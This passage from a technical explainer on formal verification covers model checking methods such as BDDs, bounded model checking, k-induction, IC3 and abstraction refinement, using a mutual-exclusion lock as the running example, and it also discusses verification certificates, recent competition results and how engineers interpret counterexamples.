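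The running time is linear in the size of the product, and therefore in the size of the model. It can be exponential in the length of the formula, because the number of automaton states can grow exponentially with that length. Formulas are usually short, so the size of the model tends to be the limiting factor. The checker creates pairs only as the search reaches them and stops at the first loop, which helps most when the system is faulty. Merz remarks that errors tend to break the conditions that keep a system within a few states, so a faulty system often has far more reachable states than a correct one. The lock with 20 processes is an extreme case.

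The table of visited pairs can still outgrow memory. One remedy is to store a single bit for each hash code, at the risk that two pairs share a code and the search skips one of them. Courcoubetis and colleagues estimate that, if the hash function scatters states at random, the number of codes needed to avoid collisions grows with the square of the number of states. By this estimate, a million states need about 50 trillion codes to keep the chance of any collision down to 1 per cent. Engineers use much smaller tables and repeat the search with different hash functions, so that a state missed in one run may be found in another.

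### Working with whole sets of states

A symbolic search represents a set of states by a formula that is true of exactly those states, instead of listing them. In the lock example, two bits can encode each process's place and one bit can encode the lock, so a set of states is a formula over five bits. The transition relation T(s, s′) is a formula over ten bits, five for the state before the step and five for the state after it. T joins six parts with "or", one for each action. The part for test₁ requires that process 1 is in n and the lock is 0 before the step, and that afterwards process 1 is in t and nothing else has changed.

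For a set S, the states one transition further on are those s′ for which

∃s (S(s) ∧ T(s, s′))

is true. The checker starts with the formula for the initial states and repeatedly adds the successors of the whole set. On the faulty lock the set grows from 1 state to 3, 6, 8, 9, 11 and 13, and then stays at 13. The layers are those of breadth-first search, but the checker computes each one in a single operation, however many states it contains. After every round it tests whether the set overlaps the unsafe states, which happens in the fourth. To print a trace, it picks an unsafe state, then a predecessor of that state in the previous set, and so on back to the start.

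This pays off if the formulas stay short while the sets grow. The 13 reachable states are exactly those that satisfy

(lock = 1 ⇒ c₁ ∨ c₂) ∧ (c₁ ∧ c₂ ⇒ lock = 1).

For 20 processes the corresponding formula is ten times as long, and it describes about 7 billion states.

Checkers commonly store such formulas as binary decision diagrams (BDDs). A BDD is built from a tree that tests one bit of the state at each branching, always in the same order, and ends in 1 if the state belongs to the set and 0 if it doesn't. Merging all identical subtrees and removing every test that doesn't affect the result gives the BDD. For a given order of the bits, each set has exactly one BDD, so the checker only has to compare two pointers to determine whether a round has added any states.

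Kenneth McMillan, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, thought of using BDDs this way in 1987. In *Symbolic Model Checking* (1992), Burch, Clarke and colleagues reported checking models with more than 10²⁰ states, and Clarke and colleagues say that later refinements raised the figure above 10¹²⁰. These figures are less impressive than they seem, because the examples were mostly circuits with a regular structure and the number of states is a poor guide to the size of the BDD.

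The size of a BDD can depend heavily on the order of the bits. For the carry bit from adding two n-bit numbers, the BDD grows linearly with n if the order alternates between the bits of the two numbers, but exponentially if all the bits of one number come first. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so tools rely on heuristics or the engineer's advice. For the middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers, every order gives a BDD of exponential size.

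The number of rounds can also be a problem. A 20-bit counter that starts at 0 and goes up by one takes over a million rounds to reach all its values, even though each set along the way has a small BDD. Burch and colleagues describe iterative squaring, which can reduce the number of rounds exponentially. It repeatedly combines the transition relation with itself, so that one application covers two steps, then four, then eight.

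### Searching backwards

The same machinery works in the other direction. The checker starts with all the unsafe states and repeatedly adds the states from which one transition leads into the set, until the set includes an initial state or stops growing. On the faulty lock:

| Steps back | States added | States in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cc0, cc1 | 2 |
| 1 | ct0, ct1, tc0, tc1 | 6 |
| 2 | cn0, nc0, tt0, tt1 | 10 |
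| 3 | tn0, nt0 | 12 |
| 4 | nn0 | 13 |

The backward search reaches the initial state after four steps because the shortest violation has four transitions. The forward search had found only 9 states by then. Two of the 13 states in the backward search, cc0 and tt1, are unreachable, but the checker could not have determined that when it added them.

Forward search wastes effort on reachable states that can't lead to a violation, while backward search wastes it on unreachable states that could lead to one. Which takes less work depends on which group is larger or harder to describe. Suppose the corrected lock also has a 20-bit counter that goes up by one whenever a process leaves. A forward search needs about two million rounds to run through all the counter's values. A backward search starts with all states in which both processes are inside, whatever the counter's value. One step back adds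 the states in which one process is inside but the lock is 0, again with any counter value, and the next step adds nothing. The initial state isn't in the resulting set, so the lock is safe. The formulas for these sets don't include the counter. Backward search tends to do well when only a few variables are relevant to the violation.

With 20 processes and no counter, forward search is better if the checker lists states one by one, because it stops after finding 21 states. A backward search would have to start from every state in which two or more processes are inside, and there are over two million of these even if each process can only be inside or outside. Backward search also needs a practical way to compute predecessors, which is easy for the lock's actions but much harder if a neural network chooses the action.

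### Bounded model checking

BDDs describe all the states the system can reach within some number of steps, but a single violating trace is enough to show that a system is faulty. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (1999), in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, proposed asking only whether a violating trace of limited length exists. Let I be the formula for the initial states and U the one for the unsafe states. A trace that violates the property within k steps exists if and only if some values of the variables satisfy

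I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (U(s₀) ∨ … ∨ U(sₖ)).

The formula contains k + 1 copies of the state variables, one for each moment. The checker gives the formula to a SAT solver for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. For the faulty lock, the formula is unsatisfiable for k up to 3 and satisfiable at k = 4. It then has 25 Boolean variables, five for each of five states, and their satisfying values encode the trace. The first five bits might encode nn0, the next five tn0, and the rest tt0, ct1 and cc1. Because k increases by one each time, the first trace the checker finds is a shortest one.

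Current tools often test only the last state, as in *Functional Reduction to Speed Up Bounded Model Checking* (2025), so the formula for k is satisfiable only if a violation occurs after exactly k steps. The solver can reuse what it learned from earlier formulas at the next k, but the checker must not skip any values. Each action of the faulty lock moves one process one place round the cycle n, t, c, so both processes can be in c only after 4, 7, 10 and so on steps. An engineer who tried only k = 5 and k = 6 would find both formulas unsatisfiable and might conclude that the lock was safe.

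For a liveness property, the formula must describe a stem and a loop, so it also requires a transition from the last state back to some state on the path, and requires that the resulting infinite trace violate the property. For the jamming printer, the formula is satisfiable at k = 2, with the states "idle", "waiting" and "jammed" and a transition from "jammed" back to "waiting". Without the loop, the path would show only that nothing has printed so far.

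Biere and colleagues tried bounded model checking on a circuit that grants one user at a time access to a shared resource. They removed some of the fairness assumptions, which made a liveness property false. Two SAT solvers each found a counterexample in a second or less at every size from 4 to 15 cells, while the faster of two BDD-based checkers took 14 seconds for 4 cells and 1,429 seconds for 15. Biere and colleagues deliberately chose examples on which BDDs do badly, so the comparison doesn't show that SAT solvers are faster in general. Later experience does support using the method to find bugs. Clarke and colleagues cite a circuit with 9,510 latches whose shortest violation had 37 steps. The solver found the violation in 69 seconds, using a formula with four million variables. In 2009 they thought bounded model checking was probably the most widely used form of model checking for hardware.

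With the fairness assumptions restored, the liveness property held, and Biere and colleagues could only report that no counterexample existed up to the lengths they had tried. On the 15-cell circuit, raising the length bound k from 5 to 10 increased the time from 1 second to 168 with one solver and from 27 seconds to 1,992 with the other. Whatever the bound, a violation may be longer, unless the engineer can show by other means that searching further is unnecessary.

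When the model is a program, the bound usually limits how many passes each loop may make and how deep recursion may go. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (2026) warns that a bound set too low can exclude the executions that contain the defect. If a loop writes past the end of a 100-element array on its 101st pass, a check limited to ten passes will miss the error.

| Method | Suited to | What it means if it finds nothing |
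|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | Safety properties of models with up to some millions of reachable states, when a shortest trace is useful | If the search finished, no reachable state is unsafe. If it stopped early, there is no violation within the layers it completed. |
| Nested depth-first search on the product | Any LTL formula, especially liveness properties of concurrent programs | If the search finished, every trace of the model satisfies the formula. With hash codes in place of full states, it may have missed a violation. |
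| Symbolic search with BDDs | Circuits and other regular systems with far too many states to list | If the set stopped growing, the property holds. If memory ran out first, there is no violation within the rounds completed. |
| Bounded model checking | Finding short violations in large circuits and programs | There is no violation within k steps. Longer traces remain unchecked. |

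## Proving that no violating trace exists

A search that visits every reachable state and finds no violation proves a model safe, but many models have too many states for that. The alternative is to find an inductive invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that no transition can break. It holds in every reachable state, so if it implies the property, no trace can violate the property. Checking a proposed invariant is usually much easier than finding one.

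### Strengthening the property

The corrected lock never uses place t, so we can leave t out of the model. Eight states remain:

| State | Mutual exclusion | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| nn0 (initial) | holds | cn1, nc1 |
| nn1 | holds | none |
| cn1 | holds | nn0 |
| nc1 | holds | nn0 |
| cn0 | holds | nn0, cc1 |
| nc0 | holds | nn0, cc1 |
| cc0 | fails | cn0, nc0 |
| cc1 | fails | cn0, nc0 |

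Mutual exclusion holds in every reachable state, but it is not an inductive invariant. In cn0, only process 1 is in the critical section, so mutual exclusion holds. The lock is 0, however, so process 2 can also enter, which leads to cc1 and violates mutual exclusion. Although no trace reaches cn0, we can't rule it out by checking one transition at a time if we assume only that mutual exclusion held before the transition.

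The remedy is to add a condition that does rule it out: "if a process is in c, the lock is 1". Four states satisfy both conditions, namely nn0, nn1, cn1 and nc1, and in the table every transition from one of these leads to another of them. The two conditions together are therefore an inductive invariant, which proves mutual exclusion. In Bradley (2011), in *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling*, the added condition F is an inductive strengthening of the property P. If I describes the initial states, T the transitions, and a prime marks the state after a transition, F has to meet two requirements:

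I ⇒ F ∧ P

F ∧ P ∧ T ⇒ F′ ∧ P′

The added condition isn't inductive by itself either. It holds in cc1, but if process 1 then leaves, the lock goes to 0 with process 2 still inside. Mutual exclusion rules out cc1, so each condition excludes the state from which the other can be broken in one step.

A completed search also produces an inductive invariant. Forward search on the lock gives the three reachable states, which form the strongest invariant. Backward search finds cc0, cc1, cn0 and nc0, leaving the four states above as the weakest invariant that still implies mutual exclusion. This invariant includes nn1, which is unreachable but can't lead to a violation. A proof doesn't have to determine exactly which states are reachable, so it can be much shorter than a search. The same two conditions are enough for 2,000 processes.

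### k-induction

An engineer who can't think of a condition to add can instead look at several steps at once. Ordinary induction assumes that the property held in the previous state, while k-induction assumes that it held in the previous k states. It has two parts:

- Base: the first k states of every trace satisfy P.
- Step: if k consecutive states satisfy P, so does every state that can come next.

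The k states in the step can start from any state, including an unreachable one. If both the base and the step hold, no trace violates P, because the base ensures that at least k good states precede any first violation, and the step then rules that violation out.

The base is bounded model checking up to k − 1 transitions. For the step, a SAT solver looks for states that satisfy

P(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ P(s₁) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ₋₁) ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬P(sₖ),

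and the step holds if there are none.

With k = 1 this is ordinary induction, which fails on the transition from cn0 to cc1. With k = 2 the proof succeeds. The base case covers nn0, cn1 and nc1, which all satisfy mutual exclusion. The step could fail only if some state that satisfies mutual exclusion led to cn0 or nc0. The lock becomes 0 only when a process leaves, so the system can arrive in cn0 only if process 2 has just left while process 1 was inside. The predecessors of cn0 are therefore cc0 and cc1, which both violate mutual exclusion, and nc0 has the same predecessors. Assuming mutual exclusion for two consecutive states thus makes the missing condition unnecessary.

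The method fails on a slightly different lock, in which a process in its critical section can also print a page without changing the state. The sequence cn0, cn0, cn0, … , cc1 can now contain any number of good states before the violation, so the step fails for every k. The method is still sound, meaning it never reports "safe" when the model contains a violation, but it is no longer complete, because it would never prove this true property even with unlimited time.

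Requiring all states in the inductive step to be different makes k-induction complete for finite models, because a path that never repeats a state must end. But k may have to be very large. If a 20-bit counter records the pages printed, a path can pass through more than a million different versions of cn0 before it reaches a violation. The condition that links the places to the lock still works with k = 1, regardless of the counter.

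### IC3: learning the missing condition

Bradley's program IC3 finds such conditions automatically. It proves a series of lemmas, each easy to prove from the earlier ones, as a person would when proving a difficult theorem. *Efficient Implementation of Property Directed Reachability*, by Een, Mishchenko and Brayton, gave the method its other name, property-directed reachability (PDR).

IC3 keeps a sequence of formulas F₀, F₁, … , Fₖ, usually known as frames. The frame Fᵢ holds in every state reachable in at most i steps, and possibly in others too, so it is an over-approximation. F₀ describes the initial states exactly. Each later frame consists of the property and a list of clauses, which are simple facts joined by "or", such as "process 1 is outside or the lock is 1". The frames obey three rules throughout:

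- Every frame implies the property.
- Every clause in a later frame is also in the frames between F₀ and it, so the frames grow weaker as i increases.
- Every transition from a state in Fᵢ leads to a state in Fᵢ₊₁.

IC3 first checks that no violation occurs within one step of the start. It then sets F₁ to the property alone and checks whether any state in F₁ can step to a violation. On the lock, the solver might return cn0. Such a state is a counterexample to induction. It shows only that F₁ is too weak to prove the property, which may still hold.

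Next, IC3 asks whether any state in F₁ other than cn0 can step to cn0. None can, since the only predecessors of cn0 violate mutual exclusion. IC3 could now add the clause that excludes just this state:

process 1 is outside, or process 2 is inside, or the lock is 1.

But it first tries to shorten the clause by dropping one part at a time. A shorter clause excludes more states, so IC3 has to check that it still holds initially and that transitions from F₁ still preserve it. Without "process 2 is inside", the clause passes both tests. The remaining parts are both necessary. "The lock is 1" is false at the start, and "process 1 is outside" becomes false as soon as process 1 enters. The shortened clause, "process 1 is outside or the lock is 1", is half of the condition that we added by hand. The full run is short:

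| Question to the solver | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can a state in F₁ step to a violation? | Yes, cn0 | IC3 tries to exclude cn0 |
| Can another state in F₁ step to cn0? | No | F₁ and F₂ gain "process 1 is outside or the lock is 1" |
| Can a state in F₁ step to a violation? | Yes, nc0 | IC3 tries to exclude nc0 |
| Can another state in F₁ step to nc0? | No | F₁ and F₂ gain "process 2 is outside or the lock is 1" |
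| Can a state in F₁ step to a violation? | No | F₁ and F₂ have the same clauses, so the property holds |

The two clauses also go into F₂ because F₁ guarantees that they hold one step later. In general, a clause may at first hold only for a few steps. Whenever the last frame can no longer reach a violation, IC3 adds a new frame and tries to push each clause forward. It adds a clause to the next frame if every transition from the clause's current frame leads to a state that satisfies the clause. IC3 stops when two adjacent frames, Fᵢ and Fᵢ₊₁, have the same clauses. By the third rule, every transition from Fᵢ leads to Fᵢ₊₁. The two frames are now the same set of states, so Fᵢ is an inductive invariant, and by the first rule it implies the property.

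When IC3 tries to exclude a state s, another state t in the frame may be able to step to s. IC3 then has to exclude t from an earlier frame first, which may require excluding a predecessor of t, and so on. If this chain reaches an initial state, it is a violating trace. On the faulty lock, the chain would run from cc1 back through ct1, tt0 and tn0 to nn0.

The process must end on a finite model because the frames can't keep growing for ever. This argument gives a bound that is exponential in the number of variables, but Een and colleagues remark that the bound doesn't explain why the method performs well in practice. They attribute much of the performance to short clauses, and their program spends about 80 per cent of its running time shortening them.

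Shortening clauses saves a lot of work on the earlier version of the lock, which has a 20-bit counter that goes up whenever a process leaves. The solver now returns cn0 with a particular counter value, and a clause excluding only that state would leave over a million similar ones. Dropping the counter's bits from the clause excludes cn0 with every counter value, so IC3 still needs only two clauses. Forward search on the same model took two million rounds.

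Bounded model checking gives a SAT solver one formula that grows with the depth and can reach millions of variables. IC3 also uses a SAT solver, but each query contains only two copies of the state variables, one for the state before a transition and one for the state after. According to Bradley, a typical run on a nontrivial problem makes tens of thousands of queries and learns hundreds or thousands of clauses. The queries are so easy to solve that his program came third in the 2010 hardware competition with a solver that was already out of date. Een and colleagues found that bounded model checking was better on average at finding violations, although IC3 found some deep ones that bounded model checking missed.

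IC3 can learn only clauses over the state variables, and some simple facts need very many clauses. For example, stating that the number of 1s among 20 bits is even takes 524,288 clauses. If a proof depends on such a fact, IC3 may run out of time even though a person could write the invariant in one line.

### Refining an abstraction

Another approach starts with a model that is too simple and adds detail only in response to false alarms. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement repeats four steps:

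1. Build an over-approximation of the model by discarding some of its variables.
2. Check it. If no abstract trace violates the property, neither does any trace of the full model.
3. Otherwise, replay the violating trace in the full model. If it succeeds, the violation is real.
4. If the replay fails, find out why, restore enough detail to exclude that trace, and check again.

If we drop the lock variable from the model of the corrected lock, we get the spurious counterexample nn, cn, cc. When we replay it with the variable restored, process 1 enters from nn0 and the system moves to cn1, where the lock is 1 and process 2 cannot enter.

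The abstract state cn stands for both cn1, which the system can reach, and cn0, from which process 2 can enter. The false alarm combines steps that lead to cn1 with steps that start from cn0. Any successful refinement has to separate these two states, and restoring the lock variable does this. The second check then finds no violation.

Refinement only restored the whole model here because the abstraction omitted so little. With the 20-bit counter, the full model has about 8.4 million states. If the first abstraction omits both the lock and the counter, the replay fails because one entry sets the lock to 1 and the next requires it to be 0. This contradiction doesn't involve the counter, so refinement adds back only the lock, and the proof needs a model of eight states. A SAT solver can often find the cause of the failure automatically by reporting which parts of the replay formula conflict.

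For software, an abstraction often records whether statements such as "x is greater than y" are true, instead of recording the variables' values. This makes it possible to check programs whose variables have no upper limit, but refinement may never end. If a proof requires the fact "x is never negative", refinement might add only that x is not −1, then that it is not −2, and so on. On a finite model, refinement must end, because each step separates states that the abstraction had merged, and this can happen only finitely often. Bradley notes that IC3 can also be seen as a form of abstraction refinement, in which the learned clauses are the added detail.

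### Leaving out equivalent traces

Many traces differ only in ways that don't affect the property. Partial-order reduction explores only one order of independent steps, and it saves more as the number of processes grows. If three processes each format a document, the three steps have six possible orders and pass through eight states, but exploring one order with four states is enough. With ten processes, one order passes through 11 states, compared with 1,024 for all orders.

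The reordered steps must not change anything the property mentions. If the property is "process 3 never finishes formatting before process 1", a checker that explored only the order 1, 2, 3 would miss the violation in the order 3, 2, 1. The formula must also avoid the operator X, because whether a requirement on the next state holds can depend on which unrelated steps come first.

Symmetry reduction merges states that differ only in the names of identical components. In the corrected lock, swapping the two processes turns cn1 into nc1 and every trace into another valid trace, so it is enough to record how many processes are in each place. For the faulty lock with 20 processes, this reduces the roughly 7 billion reachable states to 440. The property must also be symmetric. Mutual exclusion is symmetric, but "process 1 always enters before process 2" is not. If the lock gave process 1 priority,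 the processes would no longer be interchangeable.

Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids building the combined model by checking each component separately, under an assumption about the others. For the lock, let J be the condition that at most one process is inside and that the lock is 1 if a process is inside. We assume that J has held so far and that the other processes preserve it, and check only the actions of process 1. If process 1 enters, the lock was 0, so by J no process was inside. Process 1 is then the only one inside, and the lock is 1, so J still holds. If process 1 leaves, by J it was the only one inside, so setting the lock to 0 preserves J. Every process runs the same program, so this check covers any number of processes.

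Each process keeps J true on the assumption that the others do. This reasoning is valid, though it looks circular, because J is a safety property. If J ever failed, some process would have taken the first step that broke it while J still held, and the check has excluded such a step. The reasoning doesn't carry over to liveness properties, because their violations have no such first step. For example, two processes that are each required to send a message after receiving one from the other can both meet that requirement by waiting forever.

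### Certificates that another program can check

A model checker may contain errors. If it reports a violation, an engineer can replay the trace, but a "safe" result alone gives the engineer nothing to check. In 2024, the medal-winning hardware checker SuperCAR inconsistently reported some results as safe or unsafe, according to the competition's page, HWMCC (2024).

An inductive invariant can serve as evidence that no violating trace exists. For the lock, the checker would output the invariant it found, and a second program would test that it holds in the initial state, that every transition preserves it, and that it implies mutual exclusion. Each test is one SAT query. The tests are the same whether the invariant came from IC3, k-induction or a person's guess.

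Checkers often transform a circuit before proving anything about it, so an invariant may refer to variables that the original lacks. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the more general certificate that the competition therefore uses. The checker supplies a second circuit, the witness circuit, with its own property. Three SAT queries check that the original's initial states and transitions have counterparts in the witness circuit, and that the witness circuit's property implies the original one. Two more check that the witness circuit's property is an invariant, meaning that it holds initially and every transition preserves it. A quick extra test checks that the witness circuit's initial values don't depend on one another in a cycle. If all the tests pass, the original has no violating trace, because any such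 trace would have a counterpart in the witness circuit that breaks the invariant.

The competition made certificates compulsory in 2024. Checking the certificates for all 248 tasks that the winner, rIC3, solved added 34 per cent to its total running time. Across all checkers, certificates averaged 1.74 times the size of the circuit. Even with the checking time included, rIC3 outperformed ABC, a leading checker that produced no certificates. Some certificates are hard to check, however. Froleyks, Yu and Biere (2025) list tests that took an older SAT solver, MiniSat, more than ten hours, for a task that rIC3 had solved in 823 seconds.

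With a certificate, users have to trust a smaller checking program and its SAT solver instead of the model checker, and SAT solvers can produce proofs of their own. A certificate doesn't establish that the circuit matches the chip or that the property is correct. Liveness needs a different kind of proof, because an invariant can't show that something eventually happens. *Certifying rlive* (Sindoni, Griggio and Tonetta, 2025) generated liveness proofs with the model checker nuXmv and checked them in the theorem prover PVS.

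### How much current tools can prove

The October 2025 hardware competition gave each checker an hour per task on a 16-core machine. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports results for four groups of tasks. "Bit-level" tasks describe circuits as individual gates, while "word-level" tasks treat each multi-bit number as a single value.

| Tasks | Number | Most successful checker | Solved |
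|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-level safety | 330 | rIC3 | 274 (83%) |
| Bit-level liveness | 264 | nuXmv | 220 (83%) |
| Word-level safety, no arrays | 330 | rIC3 | 267 (81%) |
| Word-level safety, with arrays | 310 | Pono | 165 (53%) |

Together, the checkers left 86 of the 594 bit-level tasks and 171 of the 640 word-level tasks unsolved. The organisers had removed every safety task that all participants could solve within ten seconds, so the results cover the harder part of the collection and are a poor guide to performance on an average industrial circuit. Four of the eleven teams named their tools after IC3, including the team that won both the bit-level safety track and the word-level track without arrays.

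For bit-level tasks, the organisers counted an answer only if its certificate, a proof or a counterexample, passed their check. Of the 992 proofs they checked, 9 were incorrect, as were 23 of the 833 counterexamples. The checker AVY lost 19 of its 245 answers to failed checks, 15 of them because the violating trace didn't work and one because the check ran out of time. A faulty certificate doesn't mean that the verdict was wrong. For word-level tasks, the organisers required evidence only of violations, so the "safe" verdicts there depend on the checkers being correct. Preiner and colleagues plan to require proofs for those tracks in a future edition.

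Software is harder to verify. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, report on a competition with 36,402 tasks in C, each limited to 15 minutes of processor time. Most tasks have a known answer, so the organisers can count the verifiers' errors directly.

| Category | Tasks | Winner | Solved by the winner | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
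| Unreachable error calls | 14,375 | CPAchecker | 8,053 (56%) | 2 | 0 |
| Memory safety | 4,145 | Symbiotic | 3,834 (92%) | 0 | 2 |
| Concurrent programs | 3,124 | Deagle | 2,513 (80%) | 1 | 3 |
| Integer overflow | 8,218 | UParalizer | 6,700 (82%) | 0 | 0 |
| Termination | 2,146 | PROTON | 1,780 (83%) | 1 | 0 |
| Software systems | 4,394 | Mopsa | 1,920 (44%) | 0 | 0 |

The last category, with code from Linux device drivers, command-line utilities and an Intel security module, is the closest to everyday software and the one where the winner solved the smallest share. No single method dominates the software competition. Beyer and Strejček list 24 of the more common techniques, including k-induction, property-directed reachability and abstraction refinement, and each of the three overall medallists is reported to use ten or more of them.

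In SV-COMP (2026), UAutomizer won overall with 16,550 tasks solved, although CPAchecker, in second place, solved 21,632. The scoring gives each category equal weight regardless of its size, and one group of 6,789 tasks accounts for much of the difference in tasks solved. On that group, CPAchecker scored 8,628 points and UAutomizer scored 664. The number of tasks a tool solves therefore depends heavily on which programs the organisers collected.

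A tool loses 32 points for a wrong proof and earns 2 for a correct one, so guessing is a poor strategy. Even so, UAutomizer gave 3 wrong proofs and 7 false alarms. The third-placed tool for concurrent programs, iekke, gave 22 wrong proofs and 2,473 correct answers that were accepted.

Certificates offer less protection here than in hardware. Software verifiers produce "witnesses", which for a safe program contain invariants, but the competition doesn't yet require them for memory safety, data races or programs with arrays and floating-point numbers. The programs that check witnesses have to interpret C, which has no clear formal semantics, and they make mistakes too. The best of them overall accepted 11 incorrect witnesses for safe programs and judged 74,061 correctly. For many witnesses nobody knows the right answer, so the organisers accept a verdict if at least three-quarters of the checking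 programs that reached one agree on it. Beyer and Strejček admit that this is not completely objective.

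## Reading a counterexample and testing whether it is real

When a checker reports a violation, it prints a trace of the model, which the real system may not be able to follow. For the faulty lock, the trace was

nn0 –test₁→ tn0 –test₂→ tt0 –set₁→ ct1 –set₂→ cc1.

Before changing any code, the engineer replays the trace on the real program, or on a more exact model if the program doesn't exist yet or a failure could do damage.

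### Replaying the trace

To reproduce the fault reliably, the engineer has to control the order of the steps, because in an ordinary run process 2 will rarely test the lock in the short interval between process 1 testing it and setting it. For example, a debugger can pause process 1 after its test until process 2 has tested the lock too. If both processes then reach the printer, the violation is real, whatever the model left out. If they don't, the trace may be impossible, or the replay may have gone wrong, perhaps because the program started in a different state. To find out which, the engineer looks for the first step at which the program and the model differ.

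A counterexample to a liveness property ends in a loop. The engineer can't replay the loop forever, so they run it once and check that everything that could affect the next steps, including anything the model omits, has returned to its value at the start of the loop. For example, if the jamming printer shuts down after its tenth jam but the model doesn't count jams, the real system will leave a loop that the model repeats forever.

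Developers can also look for mismatches between the model and the code before they find any violation. In *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024), a program generates traces from a TLA+ model, replays them in the code and compares the two. After each mismatch, the developers correct the model and start again. They found message types that differed between model and code, as well as wrong branches and assignments that let the model make unrealistic transitions. But this method can miss behaviour in the code that the model lacks. Models written by a tool, such as the TLA+ models of system code that *Specula* (2026) generates, must also be checked against the code.

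*Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (2024) describes the reverse approach, which is to record runs of the real program and check whether the model allows them. An earlier project of this kind at MongoDB found a non-trivial bug, but had trouble logging the program's state consistently and matching its steps to those of the model. The lock could cause the same matching problem if the log contains a single event, "process 1 entered", for what the model treats as two steps, the test and the set.

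### Deciding where the fault lies

Even if the real system can follow the trace, the error may be in the model, the property or an assumption about the environment rather than in the system. Each of these errors needs a different repair.

| Fault | What the engineer finds | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| System | Both processes reach the real printer and their pages get mixed up. | Make the program test and set the lock in one step. |
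| Model | The processor already tests and sets the lock in one instruction, so the program can't follow the trace. | Merge the two steps in the model. |
| Property | Both processes reach the printer, but it keeps their jobs apart, so no harm results. | Weaken or drop the mutual exclusion requirement. |
| Environment assumption | In a trace that starves process 1, process 2 takes every turn, which the real scheduler never allows. | Add the scheduler's guarantee to the check as an assumption. |

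Only the first repair changes the program. The others remove the violation from the checker's output. They may still be right, but they are tempting when a deadline is close, so they should require evidence. The processor's manual could support a change to the model, and a commitment from whoever maintains the scheduler could support an assumption.

### Making the trace readable

The lock's trace has four steps and three variables, but traces from real designs can be very long and contain many variables unrelated to the error. The simplest remedy is to find a shorter trace. Breadth-first search gives a shortest one for safety properties. For liveness properties, the stem and the loop together should be as short as possible. *Counterexamples in Model Checking* (Debbi, 2018) reports that algorithms can find the shortest such trace in polynomial time for a single Büchi automaton, but memory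 is a problem. With several fairness conditions, finding the shortest trace is NP-complete. The shortest trace isn't always the most useful, since it may depend on a rare coincidence while a slightly longer one needs only common events.

The next step is to remove irrelevant variables. Suppose the lock's model also contains a page counter. The tool keeps the other values in the trace fixed and uses a SAT solver to check whether any value of the counter would prevent the violation. None would, so the tool leaves the counter out of the trace it displays.

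Another approach compares the failing trace with the most similar trace that passes. Debbi describes a C program that should store the smallest and largest of three inputs in the variables "least" and "most", and then checks that "least" is no greater than "most". The check fails on the inputs 1, 0, 1. The most similar passing trace has the inputs 1, 1, 1 and skips a line that the failing trace includes. This line stores the second input in "most" instead of "least".

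The result depends on how the tool measures similarity. In the lock's trace, adding leave₁ just before set₂ avoids the collision, because process 1 has left by the time process 2 enters. The new trace differs from the old one by a single step, but the only fix a reader could draw from it is to make process 1 leave sooner.

A better question for the lock is which single change of order would have avoided the violation. The trace has three pairs of neighbouring steps that we can try to swap:

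- If process 2 tests the lock before process 1 does, both still pass the test and both enter.
- If process 1 sets the lock before process 2 tests it, process 2 finds the lock at 1 and has to wait.
- If process 2 sets the lock before process 1 does, both still enter.

Only the second swap helps. The violation happened because process 2 tested the lock after process 1 tested it but before process 1 set it. The corrected lock makes that ordering impossible.

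### Causes that depend on other causes

Asking what would have happened without an event can fail to identify a cause when more events occurred than the outcome required. Suppose three processes pass the test and all enter, and we ask why at least two are inside in the final state. Keeping any one of them out would still leave two inside, so no single entry counts as a cause by this criterion.

Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, explains how a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl handles such cases. Roughly, A is a cause of B if both happened and B would depend on A under some contingency, meaning a change to other facts. The contingency alone must not prevent B, and A must not contain anything unnecessary. In our example, the contingency is that one other process stays out. Keeping out either of the remaining two would then avoid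 the violation, so each of the three entries is a cause. Chockler also describes a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that must change before B depends on A. Here k is 1, so each entry has responsibility 1/2. In the original trace with two processes, k is 0 and each entry has responsibility 1.

IBM's hardware verification platform RuleBase uses this definition to mark the causes of a failure as red dots on a diagram of the trace. It finds these causes by examining only the trace and the formula, not the model, which makes the analysis fast enough for interactive use. To save time, it computes an approximate set of causes, which Chockler says is correct on all but contrived examples.

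For the faulty lock, the method would mark c₁ and c₂ in the last state, because those values make the formula false. Such marking helps with a long formula, where the engineer may not know which part failed, but it adds nothing new for mutual exclusion. Explaining how both processes entered the critical section requires the program's rules and the order of events.

### Evidence that explanations help

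*A Systematic Literature Review on Counterexample Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2021) covers 116 publications from 2000 to early 2021. Diagrams were the most common way to present a counterexample (54 publications), followed by modified traces (35). Of the 54 publications that processed the trace before presenting it, 38 shortened or simplified it, 9 added a passing trace and 7 produced several counterexamples. LTL was the most common logic, used in 31 publications, compared with 10 for CTL. Only one publication dealt with real-time requirements. The NuSMV family of checkers appeared in 31 publications, the probabilistic checker PRISM in 15 and SPIN in 12.

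Of the 97 publications that included an evaluation, 16 used a new industrial application and 22 reused an existing one. Only 6 tested their explanations on users. In one of these tests, 17 developers analysed shortened counterexamples faster than the original ones.

A picture of a counterexample can mislead. The developers of a railway signalling tool rejected animation because it would sometimes show two trains on the same stretch of track, which viewers might mistake for the error. They described the counterexample in sentences instead.

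The same group later tested its own method at Bosch. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) compared raw checker output with an explanation that named the faulty components and highlighted the relevant states and variables. Most of the 13 engineers found the explanation quicker and easier to understand. This is encouraging, but the experiment had no control group and relied largely on the engineers' opinions, and two of the researchers worked for Bosch at the time.

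### Finding the other ways to fail

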